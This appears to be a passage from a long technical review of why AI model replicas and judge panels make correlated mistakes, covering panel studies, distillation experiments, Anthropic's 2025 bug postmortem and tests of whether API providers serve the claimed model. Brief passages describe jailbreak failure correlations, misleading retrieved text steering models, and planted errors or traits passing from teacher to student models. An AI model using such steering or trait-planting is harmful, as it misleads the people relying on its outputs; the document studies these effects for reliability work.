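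All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the MNLI items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. On 29 of the 51, they all chose the same wrong label, so comparing their answers could not have revealed the error. On the other 22, they split between the two wrong labels, so a comparison would have shown disagreement. Overall, the judges were unanimous on 319 items and right on 290 of those (90.9%).

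The panel is better at detecting errors than its majority vote suggests. A program that accepted only unanimous verdicts would have rejected 251 of the majority's 280 errors. But it would also have rejected 430 verdicts that the majority got right, and about one in eleven of the verdicts it accepted would still have been wrong.

Rewording the prompt, changing the label order or raising the temperature barely changed the effective number of votes on MNLI, which stayed between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the judges to reason in writing first reduced it to 1.94. Choosing judges from different companies also made little difference. The average error correlation was about 0.44 for two models from the same company and 0.39 for two from different companies. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

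### Items on which people disagree

Kohli deliberately included items on which people disagree, taking equal numbers with low, medium and high disagreement. At least 80 of the 100 annotators chose the same label on only 179 of the MNLI items. On many of the others, a judge marked wrong may have preferred a less popular but defensible label, and nine sound judges could all do the same. Of the 51 items that all the judges got wrong, 36 came from the high-disagreement group. On 22 of the 51, the most popular label got less than half of the human votes.

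Ambiguity doesn't explain all of the correlation. On the 179 items with clear human agreement, the panel still had only 2.7 effective votes. On RewardBench, where the labels don't come from a vote among 100 people, it had 2.0, although wrong labels could account for some of the correlation there.

Kohli also estimated how independent people would be on the same items by drawing ten of the human labels for each item and treating them as a panel. These human panels had 5.8 effective votes on MNLI, 4.8 on SNLI and 4.0 on AlphaNLI. The formula for effective votes converts these to error correlations of 0.08, 0.12 and 0.16, compared with 0.39, 0.35 and 0.33 for the models. Contested items therefore make people's errors correlate too, but the models' error correlations are two to five times as high.

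The comparison favours people, though, because the answer most of them give counts as correct, even when it comes from a shared misreading.

Kohli also calculates that differences in difficulty explain only 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy on MNLI and the accuracy of independent votes, or 13.5% with a finer division of the items. But Kohli measures difficulty by how much people disagree about an item. Some items may be easy for people and hard for every model. These would produce the uneven difficulty in Eckhardt and Lee's theory, but Kohli's estimate would not include their effect.

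### Twenty-one judges that beat each of their members

A panel with about as few effective votes did much better in a study from Amazon. In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) had models check claims about 12,726 products in four languages. Text describing a laptop stand with a silver finish, for example, supports the colour silver, contradicts black and leaves the weight unknown. Seven models, each with three different prompts, gave 21 verdicts on each product, which cost about 2.3 cents in total.

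The error correlation was 0.53 between prompts for the same model and 0.34 between models from different families, so the 21 judges amounted to about 2.6 effective votes. Their majority vote was still right on 95.2% of products, compared with 92.1% for the best single judge and 88.0% for the average judge. Panels of three judges were right 91.8% of the time on average when they used three models with one prompt each, and 89.9% when they used one model with three prompts. Nine judges from three families reached 93.7%.

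The reference labels make the panel look somewhat better than it is. A program generated each product text to fit a chosen label. Scarinci and colleagues accepted that label without review when the panel's majority matched it, which happened for 88.9% of products, and an expert decided the rest. For those 88.9%, the panel therefore counts as right by definition, and any dissenting judge counts as wrong.

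An annotator checked 400 of the accepted labels and overturned 12. Scarinci and colleagues estimate from this that about 2.1% of all products have a wrong accepted label. Subtracting these from the panel's correct answers lowers its accuracy to about 93%. The best single judge would match the panel only if it had been right on about three quarters of the mislabelled products that the panel got wrong, which seems unlikely. The panel's lead is therefore probably real, but smaller than published.

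The annotator overturned none of the 100 unanimous verdicts in the sample, so the true error rate for such verdicts is probably below 3%, compared with 9.1% on MNLI. The task is more clear-cut than judging contested sentences. The sampled verdicts had also passed a check from outside the panel, since they had to match the generator's target label.

### The average judge and the best one

Verga and colleagues, who popularised panels of model judges in 2024, reported that several small, varied models outperformed a single large judge. Kohli points out that they compared the panel with the average judge, an easier standard than the best judge.

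A panel of three judges that answer yes or no shows how the two results fit together. Call the best judge A and the others B and C. The majority differs from A only when B and C both disagree with A, so the panel beats A only if B and C correct A's mistakes more often than they overrule A's right answers. Suppose A is wrong on 10% of items and B and C are each wrong on 20%. If their errors are independent, B and C correct A on 6.4% of items and wrongly overrule A on 3.6%, so the panel is right 92.8% of the time, compared with 90% for A.

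Now suppose that B and C are often wrong together, so that they wrongly overrule A on 8% of items and correct A on only 3%. The panel is then right 85% of the time, which is better than the average judge (83.3%) but worse than A (90%). Something similar happened on SNLI, where the panel wrongly overruled the best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 65 more items than it corrected. On MNLI, the panel's accuracy would have improved if any one of six of its nine judges had been removed. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro would have raised it by 1.3 percentage points.

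When judges give scores, the relation to the average judge is exact. If the scores sᵢ have the mean m and the right score is t, then

(m − t)² = average of (sᵢ − t)² − average of (sᵢ − m)².

The squared error of the panel's mean score is therefore smaller than the average of the judges' squared errors whenever their scores differ. But a single judge can still be more accurate than the mean. For example, if the right score is 8 and the judges give 6, 8 and 9, the mean is 7.67.

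The best judge varies by dataset, so a builder who wants to use only one has to find the right one first. Claude Sonnet 4.5 led on SNLI and RewardBench, but on MNLI it was right only 68.3% of the time, 3.7 points below the panel. A panel can therefore be worth its cost as protection against picking the wrong judge, even if the best single judge turns out to be more accurate.

The ten small open judges in the study by Hossain and colleagues were worth 3.5 independent ones, which is more than Kohli's nine were worth, even though Kohli's were much more accurate. Researchers who use such a panel to compare two systems can become overconfident. If ten judges each vote on 100 pairs of replies, treating the 1,000 votes as independent understates the variance of the average vote by a factor of about 2.85.

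### Weighting the votes

Giving every vote the same weight seems wasteful if some judges are better than others or tend to fail together. Kohli compared majority voting with three alternatives. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points and includes the best single judge for comparison.

| Rule | Needs labelled answers | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
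| Dawid–Skene | no | −1.3 | −0.1 | +0.8 | 0 |
| Weights from accuracy | yes | +0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weights from error correlations | yes | +0.4 | +0.7 | −2.5 | +1.4 |
| Best single judge | yes, to identify it | −0.2 | +6.5 | +2.5 | +2.8 |

The 1979 Dawid–Skene method estimates how reliable the judges are without an answer key. It starts with provisional answers, works out what mistakes each judge would have made if those answers were right, revises the answers accordingly, and repeats this until the answers stop changing. Judges that share a mistake agree with one another, so the method can wrongly treat them as the reliable ones. This probably explains the loss on MNLI.

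Weighting judges by accuracy had almost no effect because their accuracies were too similar. On MNLI they ranged from 64% to 72%, and with such weights any five judges still outvote any four. The weights can therefore change little except how ties are broken, and only 11 of the 1,000 items were tied. On AlphaNLI and RewardBench, nine judges choosing between two options can't tie.

The third rule gives less weight to judges whose errors correlate strongly with those of other judges. Of the three rules, it produced both the largest gain, on RewardBench, and the largest loss, on AlphaNLI. Chance can considerably distort estimates of the 36 correlations among nine judges, so weights that suit one sample may not suit the next. A builder needs less data to estimate only how many effective votes a panel has. Kohli's estimate became stable with 200 to 300 labelled items.

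### Scores from a faulty judge

One absurd score can move an average a long way, a weakness that voting doesn't share. *ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) studied panels of model judges that score a reply on several qualities at once, such as correctness and coherence. When the program can't read a judge's output, it may record a zero for every quality. Across 13 open models, this affected 0.6% of the outputs on one benchmark and 3.4% on another, where the smallest model failed on 33% of the samples.

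One method replaces the average of the judges' scores with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the scores. Suppose the right scores for two qualities are 2.5 and 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 5. Two judges give (2, 2) and (3, 3), and a faulty one gives (0, 5). The average is (1.67, 3.33), which is 1.18 from the right point. Taking the median of each quality separately gives (2, 3), which is 0.71 away. The geometric median is (2.21, 2.79), which is 0.41 away. It does better here because it treats each judge's two scores as one point, and the combination (0, 5) is far from the other judges' points. The method needs no labelled answers and has no settings to adjust.

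Acharya and colleagues tested the geometric median by replacing a share of the judges' scores with artificial errors. When they set 30% of the scores to random extremes of the scale, a panel of three small models had a typical error of 1.18 with the geometric median and 1.45 with the average. The largest difference, an error of about 9 with the geometric median and nearly 5,000 with the average, came from scores far outside the scale. A developer could reject such scores, and an error of 9 is useless on a scale from 0 to 4. When the artificial errors were small and unbiased, the average did slightly better. With no artificial errors, the geometric median increased the error by at most 6.4%, and usually by less than 1%.

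Using more than three judges hardly improved the results further. The correlation between judges' scores was 0.49 on two benchmarks and 0.71 on the third. Those figures include agreement on correct scores, but the judges also tended to be close to the reference scores on the same samples, with a correlation of about 0.5.

The artificial errors affected each judge separately, so these tests provide little evidence about biases that judges share. The geometric median is reliable only while fewer than half of the judges are faulty. If two of three judges give the same inflated scores to a long but mistaken reply, the geometric median matches those scores exactly, even if the third judge is accurate. The average would be closer to the correct scores.

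## Why separately trained models make the same mistakes

A panel can outvote one judge's strange score, but not a bias that most of its members share. Models can share a bias because companies train them in broadly similar ways. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, much of it from the web. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on example conversations. In preference tuning, they adjust it towards replies that people or other models rate highly.

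Spiro's three forecasting models erred in the same direction. Spiro suggests overlapping training text, similar preference tuning and similar architecture (the arrangement of computations inside a model) as possible causes, but did not test any of them. Two models can also fail together for reasons unrelated to training.

### Hard questions and misleading text

As Eckhardt and Lee showed, uneven difficulty is enough to make two replicas fail together, even if they share no training text. But uneven difficulty explains identical wrong answers only when there are few wrong answers to choose from. In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026), four models answered 3,000 yes-or-no questions about the world's writing systems, and on 172 of them all four gave the opposite of the reference answer. Four models guessing at random would do so on about 188, so the count is evidence of a shared cause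 only to the extent that the models are more accurate than guessing. The reference answers may also be wrong. Ding describes a question whose answer key lists B although all four models tested answered D, and gives flawed questions and shared training as possible explanations.

Misleading text in the prompt can also lead separately trained models to make the same mistake. A program usually sends every replica the same prompt, often with documents that a search step has retrieved. If one of these documents is an email that wrongly says the supplier has cancelled the deposit, models from three companies may all return 1,380.00.

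An experiment in *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) shows how strongly such text can steer a model. The researchers took 85 wrong solutions by one model to problems that a second model usually solved, and had the second model continue from the opening part of each. As the opening part grew longer, the share of correct final answers fell from 82% to 29%, and the share that repeated the first model's wrong answer rose from 1% to 35%. When the researchers instead asked the second model to list the mistakes in the same text, the mistakes it listed were about as likely to be real in long passages as in short ones, though this doesn't show how many it missed. Still, a builder who wants a second opinion should probably leave the first model's reasoning out of the prompt, or ask the second model to criticize it rather than continue it.

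A shared prompt can link errors on different questions. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that models get right or wrong together, as they should if the questions depend on the same missing knowledge. Within one model, Ali found no such groups when drawing every answer independently, but did find them when all the questions in a run shared worked examples in the prompt or a random seed (the number that fixes the sequence of random draws). Across 24 models, the strongest pattern beyond overall skill was a preference for certain answer letters, which came mainly from one small Llama model. A builder can remove such links by changing the examples and the order of options between calls.

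### From repeated text to the most probable answer

The circle fault in the missile programs is a good example of a mistake that several models could learn in training. Nobody appears to have traced it through real training data, so the steps and numbers here are an illustration.

1. Most web pages about a circle and three points give the formula for the circle through the points. Few explain how to find the smallest circle that contains them. Company A collects text in which 90% of such passages give the first formula. Company B makes its own collection, in which the figure is 85%, since many of the same textbooks and tutorials end up in both.
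2. In pretraining, the penalty for each token is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. If the model gives the common formula probability q, its average penalty on A's text is −0.9 ln q − 0.1 ln(1−q), which is lowest at q = 0.9. Model A therefore learns to give the common formula a probability of about 90%, and model B about 85%.
3. In preference tuning, raters favour the familiar formula. Suppose this squares the odds in both models. A's odds go from 9 to 1 to 81 to 1, or 98.8%, and B's from about 5.7 to 1 to about 32 to 1, or 97%.
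4. A user asks both models for a program that checks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The right method is now the rare one, but the request resembles all those pages about the common one.

One call to each model would have produced different formulas 22% of the time before preference tuning, but only 4% of the time afterwards. Ten samples from model A all use the wrong formula 88% of the time, and ten from model B do so 74% of the time. Each new sample is drawn from the same probabilities, so resampling mostly confirms which formula the model is more likely to use.

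### Larger differences in training between image classifiers

Researchers ran such comparisons on image classifiers, which name the main object in a photograph, before they could run them on language models. Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021) studied 82 classifiers in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*. They paired a standard classifier, ResNet-50, with others whose training differed from it more and more. The smallest change was new random starting values, followed by different settings (such as the learning rate), a different architecture, a different training objective and finally a different dataset. The errors became less correlated with each step. The researchers mostly compared classifiers with accuracies between 74% and 78%, so differences in accuracy don't explain the result.

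ResNet-50 classified 76.5% of the test images correctly, and ALIGN, which had learned by matching web images with text, classified 75.5% correctly. Using the answer of whichever model was more confident raised accuracy to 83.4%, partly because training on different data gave classifiers different specialities. For example, CLIP, another classifier trained on images and text, was better than ResNet-50 at man-made objects but worse at nature.

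The experiment doesn't fully separate data from objective. The pairs whose errors differed most tended to differ in both.

### Pretraining runs and their data

Language models cost far more to pretrain than image classifiers, so few researchers have varied the process. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured how closely the pattern of safeguard failures correlated between small models. The correlation was 0.98 between models from the same pretraining run, 0.81 between separate runs on the same data, and 0.78 between runs on different data. Starting a new run lowered the correlation much more than changing the data did, which seems to contradict the results from image classifiers. A likely reason is that the text datasets shared much of the same web content, while ALIGN and ResNet-50 learned from quite different data.

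The correlation of 0.78 could also arise because all the models had the same kind of architecture, because they received the same safety tuning, or because some prompts are harder than others for any model. Factual mistakes may depend on the data more than safeguard failures do.

Hossain and colleagues tuned two judges from the same Qwen base model with different random seeds. The two judges' errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models in the same panel. By the formula for effective votes, the two Qwen judges were worth about 1.45 independent judges, while two different models with the average correlation were worth about 1.6. Changing the seed in tuning therefore makes judges less independent than changing the base model does.

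Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, found that models with the same base had more similar biases than models with the same tuning data. They tuned each of two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on its own example conversations and on the other's, with three seeds for each combination. They then measured 32 biases known from human psychology, such as anchoring, in which a model recommends a larger budget share if the prompt has just mentioned 74%. Results from versions of Llama 2 and Mistral supported the finding. However, OLMo and T5 differ in architecture as well as in pretraining text, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two matters. A bias score also measures a tendency across many prompts, not whether two models give the same wrong answer to a given prompt.

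The training objective may make models alike even if they are trained on different text. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) compares the probabilities that models assign to words with the frequencies of short word sequences. It reports that models go through consistent phases in pretraining even when their architecture, training data and size differ. We would expect this if every model learns to follow common phrasing from next-token prediction, but the comparison doesn't measure errors.

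### Learning from another model's answers

Developers often train a "student" model to imitate a "teacher" model, a method called distillation. Two companies' models that learned from the same teacher may have inherited the same mistakes. *Residual-as-Teacher* (2026) notes OpenAI's allegation that ChatGPT served as a teacher for a model from its Chinese competitor DeepSeek. Training on web text written by models could have a similar effect, even if nobody intends it.

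In *ErrOPD*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) planted an error in teachers to see whether it would spread to their students. Each teacher's task was to score eight items and return a list, but the researchers trained it to leave out the last item about a fifth of the time. This would be like the invoice program dropping the last line of an invoice. The students almost never made this error before distillation. The table shows how much their error rate rose with three training methods, across four model families.

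| Training method | Rise in error rate, percentage points |
|---|---|
| The student learns from texts the teacher wrote | 19 to 23 |
| The student writes, and learns the token the teacher would choose at each point | 13 to 23 |
| The student writes, and the teacher grades the tokens the student chose | under 0.05 |

The last method passes on so little because the student rarely makes the error, so the teacher rarely gets to approve of it. Li and colleagues express this as the speed at which the student's log-odds of making the error move. Let p be the student's probability of the error and q the teacher's. Leaving out the learning rate, the speed is 2(q − p) for the method in the middle row and

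2p(1−p) [ln(q/(1−q)) − ln(p/(1−p))]

for the method in the last row. With q = 0.2 and p = 0.0007, these are about 0.4 and 0.008, a fifty-fold difference. The formula predicts which method passes on the error, but not how many training steps it takes.

Grading only delays some errors. When the researchers trained for five times as long, three of eight Qwen students acquired the error at the teacher's rate. Students that already made the error in as little as 0.11% of their samples picked it up even in the shorter training run. This is worrying for shared misconceptions, which a student has probably met in pretraining and already repeats occasionally. The Qwen students' inherited error also didn't appear when the researchers always took the top-scoring token, so a check at temperature 0 could miss it.

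A student model can inherit its teacher's error rate but make most of its errors on different inputs. If each model independently drops the last item from a random fifth of its lists, both drop it on only 4% of lists, and comparing their outputs would catch most of the errors. The models are more likely to fail together when a feature of the input, such as a deposit in small print, triggers the mistake.

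Traits can also pass from one model to another through text that seems unrelated to them. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues had a teacher model with a trait, such as a liking for owls, write sequences of numbers. A student model trained on the numbers acquired the trait too, but only if it came from the same base model as the teacher. The experiment tested traits rather than wrong answers, but it suggests that removing false statements from a teacher's output may not be enough to keep a closely related student independent.

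### Ratings and the loss of variety

Preference tuning could push models from different companies towards the same answers if their raters have the same tastes. According to research cited in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), raters tend to favour replies that base models already find likely, even when the alternatives are equally correct. Collecting more ratings doesn't remove this preference.

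Researchers disagree about when models lose most of their variety. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study in which Liu attributes the loss to preference tuning. Liu found that after tuning, all the sampled answers meant the same thing for between 40% and 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Resampling can't reveal an error on those questions, although the repeated answer may be right on many of them.

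Other work points to a loss of variety at earlier stages. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites a study that found a large loss during fine-tuning on example conversations. *The One-Word Census* (2026), which compares one-word answers from 105 models, also places the change before preference tuning. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) found that base models' metaphors already converged on a small set of images before any such tuning, most strongly when the prompt was formatted as a conversation with an assistant. Some of this disagreement probably comes from the measures, since factual answers, single words and metaphors may not lose variety at the same stage. Fine-tuning also doesn't always reduce variety, as *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found models that were more varied than their training text.

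Less variety within a model also does not imply more similarity between models, because two models could each repeat one answer every time and still disagree. None of these studies measured whether preference tuning makes two models give the same wrong answer more often, so its role in shared errors is plausible but unproven.

### Fewer errors that overlap more

Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models share more of their mistakes, as do models with the same developer or architecture, but their regression can't show why. Better models may become more alike because they learn the same things from the same text. The overlap can also rise, as the common-cause factor can, because models stop making easily avoided mistakes.

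Suppose a tenth of invoices are hard, and two models make errors independently on any given invoice. The table compares a weaker pair of models with a stronger pair that is more accurate only on the easy ones.

| | Weaker pair | Stronger pair |
|---|---|---|
| Each model wrong on easy invoices | 20% | 1% |
| Each model wrong on hard invoices | 60% | 60% |
| Each model wrong overall | 24% | 6.9% |
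| Both wrong | 7.2% | 3.6% |
| Second model wrong when the first is | 30% | 52% |
| Phi | 0.08 | 0.49 |

The stronger models fail together half as often, yet their phi is six times as high. The rate at which their wrong answers match can rise for the same reason. If two wrong answers match 80% of the time on hard invoices and a third of the time on easy ones, the weaker pair gives matching answers in 57% of its joint errors and the stronger pair in 80%. Kim and colleagues reported this pattern, and in this example it arises only because both models improved.

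For a builder, the stronger pair is clearly preferable despite its higher phi, although a comparison catches a smaller share of its errors.

### Similar writing and shared wrong answers

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) compared models' replies to open-ended requests, which have no right answer. They gave 100 requests to 25 models, 50 times each, and converted every reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Replies from two different models to the same request had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82, where 1 is the maximum. Some replies shared whole phrases. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a line of iPhone cases. Jiang and colleagues say the causes are unclear but may include shared data sources and training on other models' text.

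Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that the study compared these figures only with replies to unrelated requests, which would have little in common anyway. They found that 20% to 32% of pairs of replies to the same request exceed a similarity of 0.8 even when they express different ideas. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. When they relabelled the original replies to the study's main example, a request for a metaphor involving time, about 90% compared time to a river and the rest used many other images. *The One-Word Census* counts only exact matches, so it doesn't need a similarity threshold.

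*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* tested whether models that write similarly also make the same mistakes. It collected replies from 38 models to 100 open-ended requests, where similar replies, such as two that compare time to a river, aren't mistakes. It then tested the same models on ten benchmarks. Similarity of meaning between replies did not predict shared mistakes. The rate of shared wrong answers, measured as a score above the chance baseline, was 0.141 for the pairs of models with the most similar replies and 0.139 for those with the least similar.

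The study then tried a measure based on file compression. A compression program shortens text by exploiting regularities in it, so two replies with the same regularities take up less space when the program compresses them together. If C(x) is the compressed length of reply x and xy is the two replies joined together, the distance between x and y is

(C(xy) − min{C(x), C(y)}) / max{C(x), C(y)}.

If two replies compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately and 700 bytes together, the distance is (700 − 400)/500 = 0.6. Part of this distance reflects only which characters the models use. To remove that part, the researchers scrambled the order of the bytes in each reply, measured the distances again, and subtracted what the scrambled versions could explain. The remaining distance reflects how the models arrange their text.

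The score for shared wrong answers was 0.167 for the pairs of models closest by this adjusted distance and 0.086 for the most distant pairs. After controlling for capability and similarity of meaning, the average rank correlation between distance and score was −0.216. It was negative on all ten benchmarks, but clearly different from zero on only four. This correlation explains about 5% of the variation in ranks, so distance is a weak predictor of the score for any particular pair. The result also depends on the adjustment, because the unadjusted distance had a slight positive correlation with the score.

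The evidence is observational, so it doesn't show that different ways of writing cause different mistakes, and the researchers did not test whether a panel of distant models performs better. But a builder can apply the method to closed models without an answer key, and it could help them shorten a list of candidates before measuring their shared errors directly.

### Making replicas differ

*Scaling Sameness*, a paper from the Australian research organisation Gradient Institute, recommends varying the models, their training, the prompts and the ways of reasoning. It also recommends adding other kinds of checks, such as human review or fixed rules, and accepts that this may reduce efficiency or consistency somewhat. It gives no measurements of how much each change helps.

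Using a model from another family is the best-tested way to reduce shared mistakes, and its effect ranges from large in Tan and colleagues' test to slight in Kohli's panel. Across two datasets, Hossain and colleagues found no consistent benefit from mixing families. Common ancestry is a particular concern when one model checks another's work, because *Is the Judge Its Twin?* reports that model judges favour replies from models related to them by training data or lineage. Companies often keep a model's ancestry secret.

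A cheaper option is to give the replicas personas, asking one to answer as an accountant and another as a sceptical auditor. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably makes replies to creative requests more varied. But the auditor may phrase the answer differently and still make the same error, returning 1,380.00. In Kohli's panel, neither rewording the prompt nor raising the temperature made the judges' errors noticeably more independent. Earlier research cited in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* found that raising the temperature reduces a text's coherence more than it increases its originality.

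Tools and retrieval change the information or method a replica uses, so they should have a better chance of preventing a shared error, though no published experiment appears to measure how much they help. A calculator would stop two models from making the same subtraction mistake, but it wouldn't help if both left the deposit out of the sum. Retrieval can supply the correct fact when a model has learned a wrong one. *The One-Word Census* cites a study in which all 27 models tested gave less diverse information than a web search, which suggests that outside sources could add some variety. Replicas would have to search separately or use different sources to benefit, because a misleading page in a shared search result would reach them all.

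A replica that differs more from the others may also be less accurate. For the image classifiers, the benefit of the difference often outweighed the loss of accuracy. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues started with a classifier that was right 82.9% of the time and added only classifiers that were right at most 77.4% of the time. The combination was right 86.7% of the time.

In the invoice program, a second model whose errors overlap less with the first's can reduce wrong payments but raise more alarms. With the overlapping pair of calls in the earlier example, the program paid 3% of invoices wrongly and raised alarms on 12%. Suppose the builder replaces the second model, which is wrong on 10% of invoices, with a weaker one that is wrong on 20%. The new pair is wrong together on only 3% of invoices and gives the same wrong answer on only 1%. Wrong payments fall from 3% to 1%, but alarms rise from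 12% to 26%, so a clerk has to check 14 more invoices in every 100 to prevent two wrong payments.

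## Reports from systems in service

Changing the model doesn't help when the fault is in the servers, where a wrong setting or a damaged chip can corrupt a sound model's output.

### Three bugs at Anthropic

Providers seldom publish details of such faults, but Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping bugs that degraded replies from the Claude models in August and September 2025.

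| Bug | What it did | Began | Anthropic's fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | Sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for very long inputs, which gave worse replies | 5 August | from 4 September |
| Output corruption | Occasionally made very unlikely tokens probable, producing Thai or Chinese characters in English replies, or syntax errors in code | 25 August | 2 September |
| Token selection | Sometimes dropped the most probable token | 25–26 August | 4–12 September, depending on the model |

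The routing bug affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic over its servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used the coding tool Claude Code in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong servers.

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic didn't start investigating until late in the month. Its tests had missed the bugs, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, and each bug had different symptoms on different platforms.

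A workaround had hidden the token-selection bug for months. Engineers added it in December 2024 after noticing that the most probable token sometimes vanished at temperature 0. The following August, they fixed what they took to be the cause and removed the workaround, which exposed a deeper bug in a fast, approximate method of finding the most probable tokens. This bug appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. Like Gray's Heisenbugs, it also depended on which operations had run before it and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), added Claude Opus 3 to the affected models only on 12 September.

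Anthropic doesn't say whether customers could have found the bugs by comparing replicas, so what follows is inference. Comparison would probably have worked well against output corruption, since two calls would rarely insert the same stray token. Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters, which takes less computation than a second call but wouldn't detect a wrong digit in an invoice amount. Comparison should often have exposed the token-selection bug too, because the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

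The routing bug would have been harder to catch. Anthropic's routing is "sticky", so once a request had gone to a wrong server, follow-up requests were likely to go there too. A second call soon after the first might have had the same problem. Calling the same model through another company's platform would have been better. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's platform and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. The other two bugs did not affect either platform.

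A customer couldn't have inferred from a single alarm that a server was at fault, because calls also disagree by chance. The customer would have had to notice alarms becoming more common. Suppose a call misreads 2% of invoices on a normal server and 10% on a wrong one, and two calls go to servers independently and make independent errors. Exactly one of the two calls is then wrong on 3.9% of invoices if no calls reach a wrong server, 4.0% if 0.8% do, and 6.3% if 16% do. The customer could distinguish the larger rise from chance after about 250 invoices, but the smaller one only after about 100,000. On these assumptions, a small customer would have had no chance of detecting the bug in the three weeks after it appeared.

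### Different replies at temperature 0

Ordinary numerical variation can also look like a fault. Thinking Machines ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times on a large Qwen model at temperature 0, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different replies, and the most common appeared 78 times, so two replies picked at random would differ at least 92% of the time.

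All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Both are true, but a comparator that checks for identical text would raise an alarm. Calls that return a short reply, such as an invoice amount, have much less opportunity to diverge.

The remedy is to make the server add numbers in the same order however busy it is. A graphics chip saves time by splitting a long sum into groups that its processing units add separately, and the number of groups normally depends on how much other work the chip has. It might add 1,000 numbers as four groups of 250 or as two groups of 500, with slightly different rounding. Thinking Machines fixed the group size, so that the chip always splits those numbers into three groups of 256 and one of 232. With this and similar changes to the other operations, all 1,000 replies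 were identical.

The repeatable version is slower. In a speed test with a smaller model, it took 42 seconds to process 1,000 requests, about 60% longer than the 26 seconds standard software took. Thinking Machines had put little effort into speeding it up, so the gap may well shrink.

If model calls were exactly repeatable, they would meet the determinism assumption of state-machine replication, and any difference between two calls on matching equipment would prove that something had changed or broken. A different chip or software version can still alter the numbers. Duplicate calls would not detect the model's own errors, because the second reply would always match the first.

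### Testing whether a provider serves the right model

Several companies may offer the same open model, and some save money by quantizing it, which means storing its numbers with fewer digits. A customer can't detect this by comparing two calls to the same provider, because both calls use the quantized model. The customer needs replies from a trusted copy to compare against, and a way to tell a real difference from chance.

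Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this into a statistical test. The tester sends the same prompts to the provider and to the trusted copy, many times each, and measures how similar the replies are by counting the positions at which two replies have the same token. The distance between the two sources is

average similarity within source 1 + average similarity within source 2 − 2 × average similarity between them.

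Suppose the trusted copy answers 980.00 to the chair invoice 80% of the time and 1,380.00 otherwise, while the provider's version gives each answer half the time. If a match counts as 1 and a mismatch as 0, the average similarity is 0.68 between replies from the trusted copy, 0.5 between replies from the provider's version, and 0.5 across the two. The distance is therefore 0.68 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.18. It would be 0 if both versions gave 980.00 at the same rate. To check whether a measured distance could be due to chance, the tester can shuffle the replies between the two versions many times and count how often the shuffled distance is at least as large.

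With 25 prompts and an average of 10 replies to each, the test typically detected 77.4% of alterations such as quantization, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. It was much worse at detecting a mild reduction in precision, from 32 to 16 bits. When Gao and colleagues compared two different models, the test told them apart every time, except for some closely related models in the Llama family.

They then tested 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven differed from the versions Meta had published, far more than chance would produce. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. A different endpoint doesn't necessarily give worse answers, and distance was only moderately related to differences in accuracy on coding problems. Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, one of the nine providers, and all of Together's endpoints passed.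 The paper discloses this and states that no provider saw the results before publication.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used the test on "shadow" services, which resell access to well-known models. At one of them, the models sold as GPT-5 and GPT-4o mini both differed statistically from OpenAI's own on mathematics and science questions. According to the paper, passing the test doesn't certify a service, since the test covers only the replies it sampled.

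### Cheaper tests for continuous monitoring

A provider may change its model after passing a test, and repeating a test that needs hundreds of replies every hour is expensive. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a much cheaper method. A program sends the letter "x", asks for one token, and records the probabilities of the most likely candidates. These vary a little with the server's load, so the program compares averages over several calls. On a benchmark of small alterations, some as slight as one step of fine-tuning, the method's AUROC was 0.915, compared with 0.670 for Model Equality Testing. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year instead of $146.

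Monitoring of 189 endpoints for over four months found 37 suspected changes. None of the providers contacted confirmed a change. Two declined to share details and two did not reply, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the changes were real or whether they made the answers worse. The method also works only on endpoints that return probabilities, and only 23% of the reachable endpoints on the model marketplace OpenRouter did.

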